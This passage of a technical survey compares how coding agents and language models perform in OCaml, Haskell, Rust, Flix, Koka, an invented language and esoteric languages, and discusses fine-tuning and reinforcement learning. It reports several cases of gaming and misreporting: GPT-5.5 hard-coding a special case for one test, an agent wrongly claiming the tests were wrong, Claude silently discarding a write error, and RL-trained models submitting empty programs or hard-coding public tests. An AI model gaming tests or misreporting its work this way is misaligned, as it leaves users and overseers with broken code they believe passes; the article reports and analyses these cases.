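Agents also use extra tokens because they sometimes solve the problem in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran Python code while working on 27 percent of the OCaml problems, 19 percent of the Rust problems and 18 percent of the Java problems. Sometimes it was doing quick arithmetic, and sometimes it wrote a complete solution and then translated it. On one OCaml problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns writing Python scripts to find a mathematical pattern, and its first OCaml program then passed all 42 tests. This is a sensible strategy for contest puzzles. It might work less well in a language with effect types, because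 a Python prototype can read files and print anywhere, and the translation would have to separate those effects from the rest of the code.

Agents that can see the tests could also cheat by writing the expected answers into the program. An LLM judge checked every run for this, and Wu and colleagues reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They found two cases in 2,000 runs, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. It had worked out a nearly correct rule, then added a special case for the one test that contradicted it. The judge may have missed other cases, but hard-coding can't have been common. The check covered only hard-coded answers, so a Rust program that used `unsafe` to get past the compiler would not have counted as cheating.

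### A small Git clone in 13 languages

Wu and colleagues did not test Haskell. The main measurement of what it costs to have an agent write Haskell comes from a less formal experiment by a developer of the Ruby language, *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (Endoh, 2026). Endoh ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to write a simplified version of the version-control program Git in each of 13 languages. In the first phase, the agent started from an empty directory and wrote four commands, such as `add` and `commit`. In the second, it added four more to its own program, including `diff` and `checkout`. Each phase came with a written specification and a test script.

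Endoh also tested Python with mypy, a tool that checks type annotations, and Ruby with a similar tool. He ran each of the 15 configurations 20 times. Three of the 600 phase runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. In one of the Rust failures, the agent claimed the tests were wrong, although the other Rust runs passed them. The table shows averages for six configurations.

| | Phase 1 (seconds) | Phase 2 (seconds) | Turns in phase 2 | Final lines of code | Cost of both phases |
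|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 32.9 | 41.8 | 7.1 | 235 | $0.38 |
| Java | 64.3 | 51.2 | 9.6 | 303 | $0.50 |
| Rust | 53.6 | 60.1 | 10.1 | 303 | $0.54 |
| Python with mypy | 52.7 | 72.6 | 12.2 | 326 | $0.57 |
| OCaml | 80.9 | 47.1 | 9.2 | 216 | $0.58 |
| Haskell | 74.3 | 99.6 | 16.4 | 224 | $0.74 |

OCaml was slow in the first phase and nearly as fast as Python in the second. Part of the first-phase gap may come from the project files that an OCaml program needs and a single Python script doesn't. Haskell showed the opposite pattern. It was the slowest of all 15 configurations in the second phase, at 99.6 seconds, although its programs were among the shortest. (Endoh's text calls them the shortest, but OCaml and Ruby are slightly shorter in his table.) The standard deviation was 32 seconds for Haskell and under 5 for Python, but the gap between their times is far too large to be chance.

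Endoh suspects that the model spent much of its time in Haskell reasoning, but says he has not analysed all the code in detail. The 16.4 turns suggest that repeated errors also played a part, since an agent that gets the program right at once needs few turns. Either explanation would fit a model that struggles with Haskell's types, and the published averages aren't enough to tell them apart.

The mypy result may be the most useful one here, because it adds a strict type checker without changing the language. Python with mypy cost $0.57 and took 125 seconds for both phases, almost exactly the same as OCaml, which has a tiny fraction of Python's training text. This suggests that a good part of OCaml's extra cost on this task comes from satisfying a type checker. The comparison doesn't settle this, though, because the annotations made the Python programs 39 percent longer, and models have probably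 seen much less strictly annotated Python than ordinary Python.

All of these results come from a single task. Repeating it 20 times makes the averages more precise but doesn't show whether the languages would rank in the same order on another task. Models did best in Elixir in the Tencent study, but when Endoh later tried it on his task, two runs took 167 and 392 seconds, compared with about 80 for Ruby. One reader suggested that Elixir is poorly suited to the task's fixed-width arithmetic, in which case these times are a poor measure of how well models write Elixir in general. Endoh also says he is biased towards Ruby, which came first.

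Time and cost also don't measure whether the agent kept pure code separate from `IO`, and that separation is the main reason for using Haskell. Unlike FPEval's puzzles, a Git clone requires the model to use `IO`, because it reads and writes files. But a program with `IO` on every function would pass the tests too. Endoh has published the generated programs, so anyone could check how widely the agent used `IO`.

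### Fixing bugs in real projects

One of Endoh's readers objected that the task favours new projects, whereas static types can help significantly when someone changes a complex existing one. Endoh acknowledges in the post that static typing may help at larger scales. The benchmarks that come closest to testing this give an agent a real GitHub repository and a bug report, and count the bug as *resolved* if the agent's changes pass the project's tests. Their Rust results differ greatly. GPT-5.5 resolved 93 percent of the Rust bugs in one benchmark and 28 percent in another.

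The higher figure comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran 11 models with the agent program OpenClaw. All 11 did better in Rust than in Python. GPT-5.5 fixed 40 of 43 Rust bugs (93.0 percent) and 39 of 50 Python bugs (78.0 percent), while Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 88.4 percent in Rust and 82.0 percent in Python. But the two sets of bugs may not be equally difficult. The Rust bugs are from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine languages, and the Python bugs are from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python tasks that people had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

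Zheng and colleagues also found that SWE-bench Multilingual leaked answers. For languages other than Python, the test environments still contained the project's later history, including the official fix, which an agent could look up. They removed this history for their standard runs. Before the removal, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points higher on the 300 tasks. Published Rust scores from testers who did not remove it could therefore be too high, making Rust look easier compared with Python than it is.

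The lower figure is from *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that collects and sets up such tasks automatically, using bugs that developers fixed in 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.5 resolved 28.1 percent of the Rust tasks with one agent program, and 29.7 and 32.8 percent with two others. The agent program made little difference, so the gap to 93 percent probably has more to do with the tasks. Those in SWE-bench Multilingual come from well-known projects such as ripgrep and tokio, and a model may have seen some of the fixes in training.

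Li and colleagues call Rust the hardest of their six languages and suggest that success may depend on the amount of training data. They base this on the best result in each language, which was 37.5 percent for Rust and 50.0 percent for Java. But averaged across all 17 combinations of model and agent program, Rust scores 29 percent, higher than C# at 26 percent and JavaScript and TypeScript at 24 percent. The ranking changes too much with the measure to support an explanation. The benchmark's results by language don't include Python.

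The early results favoured Python by a wide margin. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 resolved 48.2 percent of the Python tasks and 7.1 percent of the Rust tasks with one agent program, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 44.6 and 5.4 percent. Much of this gap may come from the tasks, because the Python ones are from SWE-bench Verified, where the average fix changes 38 lines, according to *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The average across all of Multi-SWE-bench, including those Python fixes, is 224 lines. *Multi-SWE-bench* also splits its results into three levels of difficulty, but this at best partly controls for task size, since bugs on the same level can still differ a lot in size.

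Peng and colleagues' own benchmark covers the newest models that have results by language, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tasks are much larger than bug fixes. The agent receives a written proposal for a new feature in a project such as the Python interpreter or the Rust compiler, and the original developers typically changed thousands of lines to build it. The best agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 32 percent of the Python tasks. The best result in Rust was lower, but there were only eight Rust tasks, of which one was completed.

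Peng and colleagues also measured the share of the new feature's tests that passed, even when the agent did not complete the whole task. Averaged over 28 combinations of model and agent program, this share was 46.3 percent in Rust and 31.7 percent in Python. There are too few Rust tasks for either result to be strong evidence about the language. The benchmark also assigns one language to each project, so its labels are imprecise. Eighteen of the 25 Python tasks concern the Python interpreter, which is largely C code.

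Rust tasks are scarce in the older benchmarks too. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) counts 43 in SWE-bench Multilingual and 239 in Multi-SWE-bench, compared with 500 Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified. More fundamentally, nobody can translate a bug in a Rust project into Python and keep everything else the same, as Wu and colleagues could with contest puzzles. A fair comparison would at least have to match the tasks on fix size, project size and clarity of description.

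The repository results also give little information about cost by language. Zheng and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both report what their agents spent, but only as totals or averages over all languages, so it is unclear whether the 16 to 57 percent penalty that four of Wu and colleagues' models had in Rust on short puzzles grows or shrinks in a large project. None of these benchmarks includes Haskell or OCaml, so they don't provide success rates for those languages either.

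## Koka, Flix and other languages nearly absent from training data

Public code collections hold much less Rust and Haskell than Python, but still gigabytes of each. They surely hold far less Koka and Flix, so a model writing either language has to rely on its general knowledge of programming and any documentation it is given.

To write a program in such a language, a model has to know an algorithm and express it in the language. For the price list, the algorithm is to read the lines, turn each into a number and add them up, and any current model knows it. To express it in Flix, the model must also know that effects come after a backslash, that the effect for reading files is called `FileRead`, and that reading gives a `Result` because it can fail. A model that doesn't know the algorithm will fail in Python too, so researchers can give a model the same tasks in Python and Flix to estimate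 how much of its trouble comes from the language.

### Tic-tac-toe in Flix

In *Will LLMs Help or Hurt New Programming Languages?*, Flix's lead developer describes having Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, write a tic-tac-toe game in Flix. He started from an empty project, which he thinks is harder for a model than extending an existing one because there is no code to imitate. He downloaded the whole Flix API reference and the introductory book into the project, and wrote a short instruction file that explained how to run the compiler and listed four pages about effects.

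The developer's prompt named most of the effects. He wanted the game to use `Console` for input and output and `Logger` to record the moves, with a custom handler that writes the log through `FileWrite`. When Claude asked how clever the computer opponent should be, he was inclined to ask for a perfect player but chose random moves because they are a harder test of effects. He left Claude to find out that random moves require Flix's `Random` effect and that its usual handler introduces another effect, `NonDet`, which marks unpredictable results.

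After about seven minutes of reading and planning, Claude wrote about 350 lines, and the compiler reported more than 20 errors. Most of the early ones concerned syntax and names:

- Claude used an infix operator for remainders, where Flix has a library function.
- It wrote `state.size` to read a field of a record. Flix uses `state#size` for this and reserves the dot for Java objects. The compiler's message was about a failed type conversion and gave little hint of the cause, but Claude found the right form in the documentation.
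- It had defined its own `Logger` effect, which clashed with the one in the standard library. It renamed its own effect `GameLogger` when it should have used the existing one.

The next errors were about effects. The signature of `main` had to include `NonDet`, and Claude had called effect operations with the keyword `do`, which Flix no longer uses for this. The developer had suspected that Claude's knowledge of Flix might come partly from outdated papers, and the `do` error is consistent with that. With so little training text, a few old examples can make up a large share of the Flix code a model has seen. Claude fixed both errors quickly, then a last one about a list type, and the program compiled. The game ran, and the log file contained every move.

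The developer next asked Claude to replace `GameLogger` with the standard `Logger`. Claude wrote a new handler with this signature (he shortened its name to `h`):

```flix
def h(logFile: String, f: Unit -> a \ ef): a \ (ef - Logger) + FileWrite
```

The signature closely resembles that of the `FileRead` handler in Flix's library, but it has `FileWrite` in place of `Logger` because this handler writes the log to a file. Signatures that work for any set of effects are called *effect-polymorphic*, and Python has no equivalent. The developer was impressed, but Claude had the API reference at hand and may have adapted one of the library's signatures, as a human newcomer would.

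The last request went badly. The developer wanted a tidier `main` that used Flix's default handlers, but `FileWrite` has none, because writing a file can fail. Its ordinary handler returns a `Result`, which Claude threw away with the keyword `discard`. The code compiled and its effect types were accurate, but if writing the log had failed, the player would have seen no error message. An effect checker can't catch an error discarded this way. The developer partly blames his own instructions, which asked for default handlers throughout. However, Claude's plan, written before any code, already passed the same `Result` to a function called `ignore`, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

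He got a good `main` by practically dictating it. His final prompt told Claude which construct to use, which handlers to install and in what form to print an error. The finished program had these effects:

| Function | Declared effects |
|---|---|
| `parseInt`, `cellToChar` | none |
| `displayBoard`, `promptGridSize`, `promptMove` | `Console` |
| `aiMove` | `Random` |
| `gameLoop`, `startGame` | `Console`, `Logger`, `Random` |
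| `main` | `Console`, `IO`, `NonDet` |

`IO` appears only in `main`, which is how Flix programmers are supposed to structure a program. A reader can tell from the signatures that choosing the computer's move cannot read or write files. Most of the effects were in the prompt, but Claude worked out which function needed which and declared no more than necessary.

The trial covered one program, and the developer who judged it would like Flix to succeed. He reports no repeated runs, token counts or comparison with Python. Tic-tac-toe also has many published solutions in other languages, so the trial mainly tested whether the model could express a familiar program in Flix. It does show that a model can pick up an effect system within one session if it has the documentation and a compiler, both of which the developer considers essential. He adds that the Flix compiler keeps checking the rest of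 the program after about 95 percent of compile errors, so an agent sees many errors at once and can fix them together.

### Koka has no measurements

There seems to be no published measurement of how well models write Koka, and none of the benchmarks discussed so far includes it.

According to Leijen, Koka is stable and its compiler implements the full specification, so old examples may mislead a model less than they do in Flix, which changes quickly. But Koka lacks libraries, especially for asynchronous code, so an agent would have to write more of a program itself.

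A 2014 paper from Microsoft describes how Koka's compiler can infer effects. If a model leaves the effect row out of `total`, the compiler works out `<price-file,exn>` from the body. This makes it easier to write a Koka program that compiles, but an inferred type places no limit on what the code does. If the model adds a line that uploads the prices, the compiler infers a longer row. A Koka benchmark meant to test effects would therefore have to supply the signatures and ask for function bodies that fit them.

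Without such a benchmark, the nearest evidence comes from languages that models have barely seen or never seen at all.

### PyLang, a language that no model has seen

Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Without Semantics*, invented a small language, PyLang, to be certain that no model had trained on it. It looks like JavaScript, with curly braces, semicolons and the keyword `function`, but it lacks `for` loops, classes, exceptions and a standard library. In Python, `int("1250")` turns the text "1250" into a number. A PyLang program needs a loop that multiplies a running total by ten and adds the next digit, giving 1, 12, 125 and then 1250.

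Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues used 352 problems, of which 251 were programming contest puzzles and 101 were simple utility functions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as they were, with the full PyLang specification and some example code in the prompt. They also *fine-tuned* three sizes of the open model Qwen3, which means that they trained it further on a specific kind of example. One copy of each size trained on PyLang solutions to 2,250 problems, and another on Python solutions to the same problems. The pass rates in percent were:

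| | PyLang | Python | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0 | 87.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.1 | 78.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 47.2 | 63.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 38.6 | 57.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 36.1 | 47.7 | 11.6 |

(GPT-5.4's Python rate is doubtful, because it doesn't match the paper's separate figures for the two kinds of problem.)

Fine-tuning taught Qwen PyLang's syntax. Before it, the 4B and 8B models solved no PyLang problems and the 32B model solved 7.4 percent, mostly because their programs did not parse. Afterwards, fewer than 5 percent of the programs had syntax errors, but many that parsed gave wrong answers, and every size of Qwen scored well below its Python counterpart. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues put the gap at "up to 19%", which is the 8B model's 18.8 points. Training that model further to prefer passing programs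 over failing ones widened the gap to 22.1 points, because its Python score improved more than its PyLang score. In one set-up the 32B model almost closed the gap, with 50.6 percent in PyLang and 52.0 in Python, but only because the training method had lowered its Python score.

To find out which of the two skills was missing, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether each model's PyLang and Python solutions to the same problem used the same algorithm. On 50 pairs that people had also labelled, Opus agreed with the majority label 94 percent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 used the same algorithm in PyLang as in Python for 79 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for Java and Python, so the unfamiliar language hardly changed how it approached a problem. However, Sonnet solved 112 problems in Python but not in PyLang, and only 8 the other way round. In about three quarters of the 112 cases,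 it chose a suitable algorithm but made a mistake in implementing it, such as misreading the input or running a loop one step too far.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that models understand algorithms independently of any language but can't express them in an unfamiliar one. This fits Sonnet better than Qwen. In cases where the fine-tuned 8B model succeeded in Python but failed in PyLang, it used different algorithms in the two languages 58 percent of the time. The 32B model did so 48 percent of the time. For these smaller models, writing in an unfamiliar language seems to interfere with the choice of algorithm too.

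No model in this experiment could run its program and read the error message. An agent that could do both would probably have caught many of the mistakes. In 21 of Sonnet's 112 failures, the program used `grid[i][j]`, which PyLang doesn't support, so the interpreter stops with an error. The largest group of failures, programs that run and print the wrong answer, would be harder to catch without tests.

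### Python programs that write Brainfuck

Two studies that share some authors show how much the ability to run code matters. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short tasks in five *esoteric languages*, which their inventors made difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Befunge-98, the program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in several directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. Unlambda builds programs from a few basic functions.

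The strongest models solved all 80 tasks in Python and in JavaScript, so they could work out the algorithms. With full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2 percent of the tasks in any esoteric language, even when it could use the interpreter's output to revise its program up to five times. All the tasks solved in the esoteric languages were from the easiest quarter, such as adding two numbers.

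*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested coding agents on the same tasks, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. An agent worked through all 80 tasks in one language in a single session. It could keep files between tasks, run programs locally without limit, and submit up to three answers per task to hidden tests. Both studies tested GPT-5.4, and the table compares its results. The second column gives the number of GitHub projects tagged with each language; Python has 684,596.

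| | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best result without agent (%) | GPT-5.4 as agent (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 81.3 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 7.5 |

A model that had seemed almost unable to use these languages solved nearly every task once it could experiment. Weaker models gained much less. Haiku 4.5 scored 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python bug fixes, only 6 points behind Opus 4.6, but it trailed Opus by 75 points in Brainfuck.

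The logs reveal how the strongest agents did it. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98 they mostly avoided writing the language themselves. They wrote Python programs that produce Brainfuck or Befunge code, ran the result, and corrected the Python when something went wrong. A very small generator of this kind might contain:

```python
def add_to(distance):
    return "[-" + ">" * distance + "+" + "<" * distance + "]"
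```

`add_to(3)` returns the Brainfuck code `[->>>+<<<]`, which adds the current cell's value to the cell three places to the right by subtracting one here and adding one there until the current cell reaches zero. If the agent later moves the destination cell, it only has to change the 3, not recount arrows throughout the program. On one task, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed them all.

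The agents wrote Python programs to generate their code, though nobody had told them to. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 solved Brainfuck tasks to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Python was not essential, as the two agents solved 63 and 77 tasks when they generated the code with JavaScript, and 55 and 79 with Rust. The ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the agents could write short programs directly.

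The strategy resembles GPT-5.5's use of Python prototypes before writing its OCaml programs, except that here the agent keeps using Python until the end. It would probably help little with Koka or Flix. A generator supplies named variables and reusable functions, which Brainfuck lacks but Koka already has. An agent that wrote Python to produce Koka code would still have to get the effect types right.

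### What carries over to Koka

Results on PyLang and the esoteric languages show that a model can find the right algorithm and still fail to write it in an unfamiliar language. They also suggest that a strong agent with an interpreter can overcome much of this difficulty. But these scores are poor predictors of how well a model would write Koka.

Koka is easier to program in than languages like PyLang and Brainfuck. PyLang has no standard library and Brainfuck has no functions, so programs in them are long and error-prone. Koka has lists, functions such as `map`, and syntax familiar to JavaScript programmers. Part of the gap must come from how awkward PyLang is, but the missing library doesn't explain all of it, since Sonnet 4.5 trailed by 28 points even on PyLang problems that needed few library functions.

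The agents' results also show that a language's difficulty can matter more than its scarcity in training data. Brainfuck has 16 times as many tagged projects on GitHub as Whitespace, but Haiku 4.5 solved 81 percent of the tasks in Whitespace and 5 percent in Brainfuck. Koka's papers, manual and sample programs have been public for years, so some of that text is very likely in training data.

Other differences could make Koka harder. None of the languages in these studies has an effect checker. A PyLang function can print without declaring it, so no model had to work out which effects a function has, and no program failed because of an undeclared one. Handlers, which Koka programmers use a great deal, have no close counterpart in Python or JavaScript. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues expect models to do worse in a language with wholly unfamiliar syntax than in PyLang, and they list functional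 languages as still to be tested.

Of the two young languages in the study by Giagnorio and colleagues, Gleam is closer to Koka because it is a typed functional language, although it has no effect types. The models' failures in Gleam were mostly syntax errors. Such errors made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit and 90 percent of o3-mini's in Gleam, but usually less than 10 percent in Python, Haskell and most of the other better-known languages. Some of the easy tasks that models solved required no knowledge of the language. One MoonBit task was to compute the volume of a cube, and since the prompt included the signature, the answer `return l * l * l;` was the same as in Java.

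These results come from older models, which had a single attempt each. In the Flix trial, errors came in much the same order, with grammar and names first and types and effects later, but Opus 4.5 had a compiler and fixed the early errors within a few rounds. If Koka behaves similarly, syntax errors would slow an agent down somewhat without determining whether it succeeds, and effect types would be the more informative part of the test.

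### Documentation and examples in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to put information about the language into the prompt. In the PyLang study, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues measured how much each kind of information helped. Sonnet 4.5 passed 16.5 percent of the problems with only the specification and 40.3 percent when short code samples were added, for instance for reading input. With an explicit rule about `grid[i][j]` but no samples, it passed 37.4 percent, and with both it reached the 58.0 percent in the table. Sonnet kept writing `for` loops even though the specification already contained everything it needed to know. For the older Sonnet 4, adding rules without samples lowered the pass rate from 12.5 to 8.2 percent.

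Giagnorio and colleagues compared two kinds of help in Gleam and MoonBit. One added the five functions most similar to the task, retrieved from a collection, to the prompt. The other added a summary of relevant passages from the official documentation. Code examples worked slightly better overall and reduced syntax errors by 15 percent, compared with 9 percent for documentation. With either kind of help, GPT-4o still failed most of the 227 hard puzzles. Its pass rate in MoonBit rose from 0.9 percent to 8.1 percent with code examples and 6.1 percent with documentation. In Gleam, it rose from 1.0 percent to 1.2 percent with code examples and 2.2 percent with documentation.

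Sharma and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they tried to pass the generator strategy on to weaker agents. They gave three agents a written description of it, which advised them to use a generator, build reusable parts and test locally. They then also gave them a small library of working Python helpers, without any solved tasks. These are the numbers of Brainfuck tasks solved out of 80:

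| | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many tasks as Opus 4.6 had without it. Haiku could not use the library, and more interpreter runs didn't help it either. The stronger agents did not succeed just by using more tokens. Sharma and colleagues report on the project's website that, in a separate comparison on the first 20 Befunge-98 tasks, Opus solved all of them with about half of Sonnet's output tokens.

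In all three studies, working code helped models at least as much as a description did, and usually more. A programmer who wants an agent to write Koka or Flix should therefore probably give it a few good functions with handlers and narrow effect types as well as the manual. The Flix developer similarly expects an existing project to be easier for a model than an empty one. His trial relied on documentation, but that documentation is full of sample code.

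Reported scores are higher on VeraBench, a benchmark for Vera, a new language designed for language models. With the full specification in the prompt, six models solved between 78 and 100 percent of 50 problems in Vera and between 86 and 96 percent in Python. Claude Opus 4 scored 88 percent in Vera and 96 in Python, while Kimi K2.5 scored 100 and 86. These are the project's own results on a small set, and the high Python scores suggest that many of the problems are easy. The results hint that models given a specification can solve most simple problems in a new language that suits them.

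### Training on the new language

A company that uses its own language every day may prefer to train a model on it. Giagnorio and colleagues compared several ways of doing so, and their results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on the hard puzzles show how much more training achieves than prompting:

| Pass rate (%) | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five code examples in the prompt | 1.3 | 5.8 |
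| Fine-tuning on functions with descriptions | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| More pretraining on all available text | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| The same, plus instruction transfer | 26.1 | 32.6 |

More pretraining beat fine-tuning, probably because pretraining can use every file. Fine-tuning needs functions that come with a description, and these supplied only 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and 0.5 million of MoonBit. The pretraining sets had 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit.

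Model makers usually release a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction version, which follows requests. Extra pretraining tends to damage the instruction version, so Giagnorio and colleagues applied it to the base version. They then used *instruction transfer*, which subtracts the base model's original weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from those of the instruction version and adds the difference to the newly trained model. This step needs no further training and only ordinary processors.

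The same Qwen model passed 31.6 percent of these puzzles in Haskell, which has hundreds of times more public projects than MoonBit. After extra training on a modest 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit text, its MoonBit score had caught up with its Haskell score but was still far below its 70.6 percent in Python. Doing the same for Koka would probably take about as much text, and it is not clear that so much exists.

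Pham, Lang and Le-Cong (2026), in *FPMoE*, worked with more text, about a billion tokens of Haskell and OCaml plus a larger amount of Scala. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and tested on the 721 LeetCode puzzles of FPEval:

| Pass rate (%) | Haskell | OCaml | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, unchanged | 4.9 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuned on one language | 3.4 | 3.2 | 11.7 |
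| Fine-tuned on all three | 4.5 | 1.0 | 11.1 |
| FPMoE, built from the same model | 11.0 | 12.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, unchanged | 14.5 | 17.6 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 52.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1 | 73.4 | 41.4 |

Fine-tuning on a single language left Haskell and Scala slightly worse than before, and mixing the languages halved the OCaml score, perhaps because the model confused them. FPMoE keeps them apart. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains several alternative versions of some of its layers, called experts. Pham and colleagues trained one expert each on Haskell, OCaml and Scala, and a fourth on all three. For every token, a small router picks two of the three language experts and weights their outputs. The shared expert always contributes. Written as a formula, the output of such a layer is

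output = g₁ · E₁(h) + g₂ · E₂(h) + λ · E_shared(h)

where h is the model's internal representation of the text at that point, E₁ and E₂ are the two chosen experts, g₁ and g₂ are the router's weights, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model also computes from h.

Pham and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. The full model passed 14.8 percent on average over the three languages. It passed 13.1 percent without the shared expert, and 11.6 percent when all experts started from the same mixed training. The ordinary model fine-tuned on all three languages passed 5.5 percent. So most of the gain comes from having several experts, and about three points come from giving each expert its own language from the start.

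Qwen2.5-Coder 14B outscores FPMoE in every language in Pham and colleagues' table, although they say FPMoE matches models several times its size, including Qwen. Their size comparison is also unclear, because they count two active experts per token but describe three, two language experts and a shared one. FPMoE is better than other small models but still far from usable for Haskell, where it fails 89 percent of the puzzles.

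In Haskell, it also had less "imperative" code among its correct programs than GPT-5, at 70 percent compared with 88. FPEval's script for this measure counts harmless `let` bindings, so the measure is weak evidence about side effects.

To add Koka to FPMoE, one would have to retrain the whole model and collect enough Koka code to train an expert. *Reinforcement learning* needs no existing code, because the model learns from its own attempts. It writes programs, a test harness checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that works for almost any language. It judges a program only by what the program prints for a given input, so a single checker works for every language. To add a language, a person writes a short configuration file with the commands to install and run it and a sentence or two of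 advice for the model.

They first had a language model rewrite existing Python exercises into this form. An exercise that asked for a Python function `is_not_prime` became a request for a program that reads a number and prints "True" or "False". During training, the model writes 32 programs for each problem. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all tests and 0 otherwise, and the training method compares each reward with the others in its group:

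advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If one of the 32 programs is correct, the average reward is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174. The correct program gets an advantage of about +5.6 and the others get about −0.18 each, so training strongly reinforces the correct one. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

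A model that knows nothing about a language could therefore never start learning, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that learning began from a pass rate as low as 0.09 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)³², or 2.8 percent. Their main training set has 5,369 problems, so if all were equally hard, about 150 of them would produce at least one success in one pass. For OCaml and Fortran, they raised the starting rate by showing OpenAI's o3 some of the model's faulty programs, asking it for advice, and adding that advice to every prompt. Setting up each of these languages took about an hour.

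The method worked on Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that it made Qwen3 4B as good as other open models of 16 to 70 billion parameters, and that their models were the best open ones under 16 billion parameters in all five languages. Reinforcement learning achieved less in the PyLang study, where it raised the 8B model's pass rate from 38.6 to 41.5 percent. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of correct PyLang programs to reinforce, which is hard to reconcile with learning from 0.09 percent. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the number of problems and how they reward partial success, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

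OCaml is the only one of the five languages that resembles Koka, and its compiler doesn't check effects. There are few technical obstacles to adding Koka, since its compiler runs from the command line. But the reward depends only on what the program prints, so a Koka program with `io` in every signature would earn the same reward as one with narrow effect rows, and the broad version is easier to write. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw models exploit similar gaps when they tried giving partial credit, for example for programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong answer. The models tended to learn to submit empty programs or to hard-code the public tests. Teaching a model to write narrow effect types would require a test harness that checks the signatures as well as the output.

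## Capability-safe subsets of Scala and JavaScript

A model writing Koka must handle both an unfamiliar language and effect types. Language designers can avoid the first difficulty by starting from a familiar language and removing the features that let code reach files, the network or shared data without permission. The syntax and most of the library stay the same, so most of what a model has learned still applies, but some common coding patterns now cause errors.

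Models can find it hard to suppress habits, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with `for` loops in PyLang. A subset of Scala or JavaScript could make this harder, because the training text is full of programs in the same language that use the forbidden features. But the list of forbidden features is short, and a model that sees an error message often knows another way to write the same code.

Scala's safe mode and hardened JavaScript are the two subsets with the most material on language models. The Scala compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs, while JavaScript has no such check, so code that breaks the rules fails when the offending line runs.

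### Capture sets in Scala

Scala 3 has an optional extension called *capture checking* that tracks capabilities in types. Scala's documentation describes it as "highly experimental and unstable". If `log` is an open file, and so a capability, then `Logger^{log}` is the type of a logger that may write to it. The part in braces is the *capture set*, the capabilities that a value can use. A value with an empty capture set is *pure*, so no code can reach a file through it.

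Function types have capture sets too, and programmers attach them to the arrow:

- A `String -> Int` function uses no capabilities.
- A `String ->{log} Int` function may use `log`.
- A `String => Int` function, with the arrow of ordinary Scala code, may use any capability.

The function `sumPrices` below adds up the prices in a list of lines. To turn each line into a number, it accepts only a pure function:

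```scala
def sumPrices(lines: List[String], parse: String -> Int): Int =
  lines.map(parse).sum

// accepted
sumPrices(lines, line => line.toInt)

// rejected
sumPrices(lines, line => { log.write(line); line.toInt })
```

Each call passes a *closure*, a function that can use variables from the surrounding code. The accepted closure only converts text. The rejected one also writes every line to a file, so its type is `String ->{log} Int`, and the compiler reports that the capability `log` cannot flow into an empty capture set.

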